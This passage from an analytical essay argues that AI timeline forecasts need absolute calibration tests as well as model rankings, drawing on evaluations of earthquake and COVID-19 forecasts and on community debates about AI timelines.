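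The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought Yudkowsky had beaten Hanson on some points, but not on whether a small team could suddenly take over the world with AI, because the leading projects had become so large and expensive. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, the forum where they were debating, replied that teams of about ten people would keep making some of the most important advances. Christiano answered that the argument was unproductive unless people made specific predictions. Ten months later, OpenAI published the list of contributors to GPT-4, and Davis counted 290 names. Habryka agreed that this was evidence against the small-team view, but added that the view had always allowed for large teams too.

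## Is a ranking enough for someone who must act on the forecast?

Someone deciding whether to take a precaution needs to know whether the probability of an event is above some threshold. Posterior odds can identify the better of two models, but both models' probabilities may still be on the wrong side of that threshold.

### A right ranking and a wrong decision

Suppose a company can pay $25 million for a precaution that would prevent a $100 million loss if AI reaches some milestone by the end of 2028. The precaution is worth its cost if the probability of the milestone is above 25%. The company has two timeline models. The one the evidence favours gives a 10% chance and the other gives 2%, so the company doesn't pay.

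For 20 earlier milestones, models like the favoured one gave each a 10% chance and models like the rival gave each 2%. AI reached eight of the 20, or 40%. If the milestones were independent, this record is about 140,000 times as likely under the 10% forecasts as under the 2% forecasts, so the ranking is hardly in doubt. But if 10% had been right, the chance of AI reaching eight or more would have been about 1 in 2,400.

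If 40% is also the right probability for the new milestone, the expected loss without the precaution is $40 million, and refusing to pay $25 million for it costs the company $15 million on average. Averaging the two models wouldn't have helped, because every weighted average of 2% and 10% is below the threshold.

How far the company should move from 10% towards 40% depends on the length of the record. Suppose it originally gave the 10% the same weight as a record of 20 cases with two events. Adding the real record gives ten events in 40 cases, or exactly 25%. A real record of 40 milestones with 16 events would have given 18 in 60, or 30%, and the company should have paid. The company also has to judge whether the new milestone resembles the old ones.

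Bradley, Frigg and colleagues explain how a good model can produce bad probabilities. Weather, climate and financial forecasters often run a model many times from slightly different starting points and treat the share of runs in which an event happens as its probability. This accounts for uncertainty about the starting point but not for errors in the model's structure. In a nonlinear model, even a tiny structural error can make the probabilities seriously misleading for decisions. Timeline models that simulate many possible histories have the same weakness, because every history follows the same equations.

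Testing models on new data doesn't remove the danger. *The Forecast Trap* (2022) describes decisions that turn out badly even though the model was selected by its proper score on data it hadn't been fitted to.

### When does a ranking suffice?

The company's decision depends on its threshold as well as on the probabilities:

| Threshold | Rival model (2%) | Favoured model (10%) | Past frequency (40%) |
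|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | pay | pay | pay |
| 5% | don't pay | pay | pay |
| 25% | don't pay | don't pay | pay |
| 50% | don't pay | don't pay | don't pay |

If its threshold is 1% or 50%, the company needs neither the ranking nor the calibration record. At 5%, the ranking is enough, even though the favoured model is miscalibrated. The company needs the calibration record only at 25%.

This reasoning is safe only if the range of credible probabilities is wide enough. Someone who considered only 2% and 10% would have thought 25% was safely above both. To choose a sensible range, they need to know roughly how wrong such models tend to be, and posterior odds don't provide that information.

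A ranking is often enough for researchers choosing which model to develop further, because they expect to keep correcting its faults. In *Select earthquake forecasting models demonstrate consistency with prospective decadal observations in California*, Bayona, Serafini and colleagues (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed only in how finely they smoothed earthquake probabilities across the map. The version with finer smoothing did significantly better over three and a half years, which is a good reason to build on it whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

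With very few events, however, a ranking may be too unstable even for this. *Earthquake forecasting from paleoseismic records* reports a test on 93 fault segments with dated prehistoric earthquakes. Removing the latest earthquake from each record changed the best-ranked model for 47 of them.

People who publish forecasts usually don't know their readers' thresholds. Marzocchi and Montanari, who led an Italian task force on forecasting natural hazards, recommend that scientists provide probabilities and decision-makers choose the thresholds. Designers of nuclear power plants, for example, usually plan for a high percentile of the hazard estimates, not the average.

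Some tsunami warning systems have not separated forecasting from deciding when to warn. In the Mediterranean and north-east Atlantic, officials have traditionally used the earthquake's expected characteristics to look up the alert level in a table. The table implies some balance between false alarms and missed tsunamis, but often nobody has explicitly chosen that balance. If scientists instead publish a probability distribution, officials can choose how cautious to be. To choose well, they need reliable probabilities, so a forecast for many users needs to include some evidence that its probabilities are reliable.

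### Ontological error and the experimental concept

Earthquake forecasters also have several rival models and few large events to test them on. Marzocchi and Jordan (2014), in *Testing for Ontological Errors in Probabilistic Forecasting Models of Natural Systems*, set out a way of testing a whole set of models at once. Their framework has three levels of uncertainty:

- Aleatory variability is the randomness that remains even if the model is right, such as whether a flood with a 1% annual chance happens this year.
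- Epistemic uncertainty is uncertainty about which model is right. The spread of the models' probabilities represents it.
- Ontological error is an error in the whole description, including its stated uncertainty. It occurs when the true frequency is outside the range that the models allow.

Posterior odds address only epistemic uncertainty, by moving belief from one model to another.

Marzocchi and Montanari fitted four standard curves to the highest flow in each year from 1951 to 2021 on the Kamp River in Austria. On average, the curves give a 1 in 500 chance each year of a flow above 347 cubic metres per second, but each curve gives a somewhat different probability. They fitted a distribution to the four probabilities and kept its width as part of the forecast. An average alone would hide this information, since models that agree and models that disagree widely can have the same average.

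To test for ontological error, the forecaster needs an observed frequency to compare with this distribution, and must therefore choose which observations to count together. Marzocchi and Jordan call that choice an experimental concept. For the river, the forecaster could record a 1 for each year in which the flow exceeds a certain level and a 0 for every other year. The forecaster must judge these observations to be exchangeable, meaning that changing their order wouldn't change their joint probability. A theorem by Bruno de Finetti then implies that the sequence has a definite but unknown long-run frequency.

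The "ontological null hypothesis" is that the true frequency of the forecast events is a random draw from the distribution fitted to the models. Suppose a set of timeline models gives some class of milestones an average probability of 10%, and the fitted distribution puts 95% of its weight between 3% and 21%. Under this hypothesis, the chance that eight or more of 20 such milestones occur is about 0.5%, compared with 0.04% if the true frequency is exactly 10%. Allowing for disagreement between the models makes this result more likely, but it is still strong evidence against the whole set.

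Marzocchi and Jordan (2018), in *Experimental concepts for testing probabilistic earthquake forecasting and seismic hazard models*, show that different experimental concepts test different features of a model. For AI, one concept could cover the time horizon of every new system METR tests, and another could cover companies' quarterly revenue. Exchangeability would be questionable for both, because later observations may differ systematically from earlier ones if progress speeds up. Forecasters might solve this problem by conditioning on explanatory variables, such as the computation used in training, which the framework allows.

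Conventional methods for combining models make this test impossible because they merge the forecasts into one. Herrmann and Marzocchi (2025), in *Ontological ensemble modelling to account for different kinds of uncertainties*, describe a combined earthquake model that keeps the individual forecasts and their spread, but they still had to develop the tests for it.

### How do earthquake forecasters test their models?

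The Collaboratory for the Study of Earthquake Predictability (CSEP), an international group, tests forecasts made before the earthquakes happen, under rules agreed in advance. It uses consistency tests to check whether a model's forecasts are statistically compatible with the earthquakes that occurred, and comparison tests to measure how much better one model forecast them than another.

In one CSEP experiment, 27 models produced 51,625 next-day forecasts for California between August 2007 and August 2018. Bayona and colleagues tested 21 of the models against 597 earthquakes of magnitude 3.95 or more.

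| What the consistency test checked | Models that passed, out of 21 |
|---|---|
| Total number, assuming earthquakes are independent | 2 |
| Total number, allowing for more variation | 20 |
| Locations | 15 |
| Magnitudes (stricter of two tests) | 20 |

The first two results differ so much because earthquakes trigger other earthquakes, which makes their number vary more than if they were independent. Bayona and colleagues estimated the extra variation from historical records. An evaluator who ignored the errors that AI forecasts share would underestimate the variation, as the first test did, and would reject too many forecasters.

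In the comparison tests, however, two models practically tied for first place between January 2009 and September 2010. They were STEP (Short-Term Earthquake Probability) and an early version of ETAS, a family of models in which each earthquake can trigger more. Each gained 5.85 units of log score over a benchmark with unchanging forecasts for every map cell where an earthquake occurred, which is a likelihood ratio of about 350 per cell.

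Yet over the whole experiment, these two models were among the worst at passing the location test. STEP concentrated its probability on too few places, and the early version of ETAS spread it too widely. A rescue service that chose STEP because of its rank might have prepared too small an area.

A model can also be consistent over many years and still fail on the most important days. All the available models forecast too few earthquakes for the days when four major sequences began, although nearly all passed the less strict test of the total number of earthquakes.

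A comparison test can rank models even when all of them fail. In an Italian experiment that Taroni (2018) describes, none of the three-month models with constant earthquake rates produced consistent forecasts. *Comparative evaluation of earthquake forecasting models* (2024) proposes that CSEP also split scores into calibration and discrimination, and applies the method to five models for Italy.

### What did the COVID-19 Forecast Hub report?

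The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub collected weekly forecasts from dozens of teams and combined them into an ensemble. Its evaluators published relative scores and interval coverage side by side.

The relative scores use the weighted interval score, which *EpiFlow* (2026) describes as the de facto standard in epidemic forecasting. The score for a single interval is its width, plus a penalty if the outcome falls outside it. For an 80% interval, the penalty is ten times the distance from the outcome to the nearer end. An interval of 100 to 200 deaths scores 100 if the outcome is inside it and 400 if there are 230 deaths. Lower scores are better, and the full score is a weighted combination of the scores for several intervals.

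Evaluators then compare all pairs of models and scale the results so that a simple baseline scores 1. The baseline's central forecast is that deaths will stay at last week's level. Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, give these results for forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead:

| Model | Relative score | Coverage of 50% intervals | Coverage of 95% intervals |
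|---|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 0.61 | 53% | 90% |
| UMass-MechBayes | 0.63 | 56% | 93% |
| GT-DeepCOVID | 0.75 | 41% | 84% |
| USC-SI_kJalpha | 0.75 | 22% | 52% |
| IHME-SEIR | 0.79 | 25% | 59% |
| Baseline | 1.00 | 51% | 88% |

GT-DeepCOVID and USC-SI_kJalpha have the same relative score, but almost half the outcomes fell outside USC-SI_kJalpha's 95% intervals. The baseline has a much worse score than USC-SI_kJalpha but much better coverage. A hospital might reasonably have preferred USC-SI_kJalpha for a single best guess, but it should not have relied on that model's intervals to judge how bad the next month could get.

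Of the 28 models, 18 beat the baseline, but none had 95% intervals that contained at least 95% of outcomes. The ensemble ranked first overall and came close to that coverage.

Case numbers were harder to forecast. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million forecasts. The ensemble beat the baseline overall and was among the best models, but its intervals were unreliable when cases rose quickly. In November 2020, its 95% intervals for the following week contained fewer than half of the outcomes across states and territories. After repeated failures like this, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021.

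The agency withdrew a forecast because it had failed an absolute test, even though it ranked near the top. The ranking alone would have supported continuing to publish it. Epidemic forecasters still report both relative and absolute measures. For example, *Retrospective evaluation of trained and untrained probabilistic ensemble forecasts* reports both for influenza forecasts from 2022 to 2025.

### Can forecasters of AI timelines do the same?

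The most obvious objection to requiring reports of long-run calibration is that the requirement would be impossible to fulfil, because there are too few outcomes. The evaluation of COVID-19 death forecasts covered more than half a million predictions, but nobody can yet compare any forecast of transformative AI with the date it arrives.

Forecasters can get some evidence from backtests, in which they fit a model to data up to an earlier date and compare its forecasts with what happened next. The study of prehistoric earthquakes did this by hiding the latest earthquake on each of its 93 fault segments. The 95% intervals from a weighted average of several models contained 79 of the hidden dates, or 85%. If the intervals had been right and the segments independent, coverage this low would have had a probability below 1 in 1,000. A simpler model, in which earthquakes happen at a constant average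 rate, covered 89 dates, or 96%, but its intervals were twice as wide on average. It was better calibrated but less informative, so a backtest should report the width of the intervals along with their coverage.

A backtest is weaker evidence if the model's designer already knew the later data. Marzocchi and Montanari reserve the word "calibration" for tests on independent data and use "consistency" for the rest. Testing a timeline model designed in 2026 on the horizons of 2025 would usually show only consistency.

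Forecasters can also publish intervals for intermediate indicators, such as time horizons, revenue and the speed of AI research, and report how many outcomes fall inside them. The AI Futures Project's model failed such a test within months, when METR's estimate of the research speed-up was above almost all of the model's predicted range. Readers learned this long before they could check the model's dates. A good record on the indicators would be less informative than a bad one, because the assumed link between the indicators and the milestone might still be wrong.

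Another objection is that forecasters will choose indicators that are easy to score. Questions about benchmarks have clear answers within a year, while questions about whether AI can run a company may never have one. A record can also look better because it happens to leave out a difficult period. The best-calibrated COVID-19 case model, LNQ-ens1, stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave, so its record excludes the two later surges in which other models did badly.

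CSEP reduces this problem by fixing the region, the magnitudes and the tests in advance. Someone publishing a timeline model could similarly commit to forecasting the results of every system that METR tests over the next two years, and publicly count any missing forecasts. This would prevent selective reporting, though it wouldn't make METR's tasks representative of all work.

Critics could also object that a model's good short-term record gives false reassurance about its long-term forecasts. In Cramer and colleagues' evaluation, forecasts four weeks ahead had about 76% more error than forecasts one week ahead. For the two teams that forecast 20 weeks ahead in every state, the error was 2.9 to 4 times as large as at one week. Much of the increase occurred because the forecasts did not allow for a rise in deaths. Two US earthquake models likewise passed all their consistency tests over two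 five-year periods but tended to forecast too few earthquakes over 40 years.

Averages can hide the same problem even at a fixed horizon. If a forecaster's 95% intervals contain 97% of outcomes in nine calm weeks out of ten, but only 40% in the tenth, during a surge, overall coverage is still 91%. For AI, the equivalent of a surge would be a period when AI greatly accelerates its own development. Forecasters should therefore report coverage separately for each horizon and for periods of rapid change, though they can't report it for conditions that haven't occurred.

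Requiring forecasters to report calibration might also lead those worried about their record to publish vaguer, safer and less useful work. Lifland told AXRP that vague statements are more likely to be true, though he said that specific hypotheses are still worth giving. But a calibration report needn't cover every detail of a scenario if forecasters clearly separate illustrations from the claims they assign probabilities to.

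When no relevant record exists, a forecaster can say that calibration is unknown. Marzocchi and Montanari accept that with few or no data, experts can assess reliability only by judgement. A reader can still use the forecaster's statement. The company in the earlier example could calculate that its decision changes if the true probability is above 25%. A probability of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, and 25% means odds of 1 to 3, so an error of only a factor of three in the model's odds would be enough to change the decision. Someone who knows that nobody has tested the model should take an error of that size seriously.

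### Is "I don't know" better than a number?

Eliezer Yudkowsky argues that people are sometimes better off with no model. In a comment under his December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that admitting ignorance beats saying "a bunch of wrong stuff". He was criticising Cotra's biological anchors model, whose premises he considered clearly false. In the post itself, he argues that bad AI timelines at Open Philanthropy, the foundation where Cotra worked, influenced funding and displaced more sensible beliefs.

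The company's decision shows how he could be right. Someone who ignored both timeline models and treated the milestone as a coin flip would have paid for the precaution and, on average, done $15 million better than someone who trusted the favoured model. But if events given a 10% chance did happen 10% of the time, treating them as coin flips would have cost $15 million on average. Ignoring a model is better only if the model is wrong enough, and finding that out requires an absolute test or a good argument against its premises.

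Someone who answers "I don't know" still has to choose. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, Open Philanthropy had $20 billion and probably most of the money in the field when it was using Cotra's report. Open Philanthropy had to decide how much to spend on AI safety and how soon. Waiting for a better model would also have been a decision, and would have made sense only if the chance of transformative AI arriving soon was low enough.

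Yudkowsky accepted that it may be fair to ask someone who rejects an estimate which way it is wrong, and he said Cotra's timelines were too long. Knowing the direction is more informative than "I don't know" but may not be enough for a decision. If the company learned only that 10% was too low, it still wouldn't know whether the right number was 15% or 40%.

A commenter replied that Yudkowsky had implied a forecast of his own by making a bet about 2030 and suggesting in a tweet that young children might not live to see kindergarten. The commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 for AI capable of destroying humanity, and argued that if such AI arrives after 2037, this implicit forecast will look worse than Cotra's explicit one. That inference may be unfair, since a bet and a tweet don't determine a probability distribution. But without a stated number, nobody can score the forecast properly,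 and its author can't learn much from the result.

Titotal's critique of the *AI 2027* model raised the same issue. One reader asked which "less shoddy toy models" to base their life decisions on instead, and the AI Futures Project challenged others to produce a better forecast.

*The practical value of flawed models*, another reply to titotal, argues that preparing too late for mass unemployment or AI-assisted weapons could do much more harm than preparing too early. It also questions whether governance plans "robust to extreme uncertainty" exist, and whether they would be good plans if they did. If no plan works well across the whole range of credible dates, people have to choose which part of that range to plan for, and they need probabilities to choose sensibly.

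If one kind of mistake is worse than the other, that changes the threshold for acting, not the probability of the event. If a government can prepare cheaply for a disaster, its threshold might be 1%, and the difference between 10% and 40% won't change what it should do. A student thinking of leaving university because of short timelines may have a threshold well above 10%, so that difference could matter a great deal. Knowing that the 10% came from the better of two models wouldn't be enough for the student to decide.
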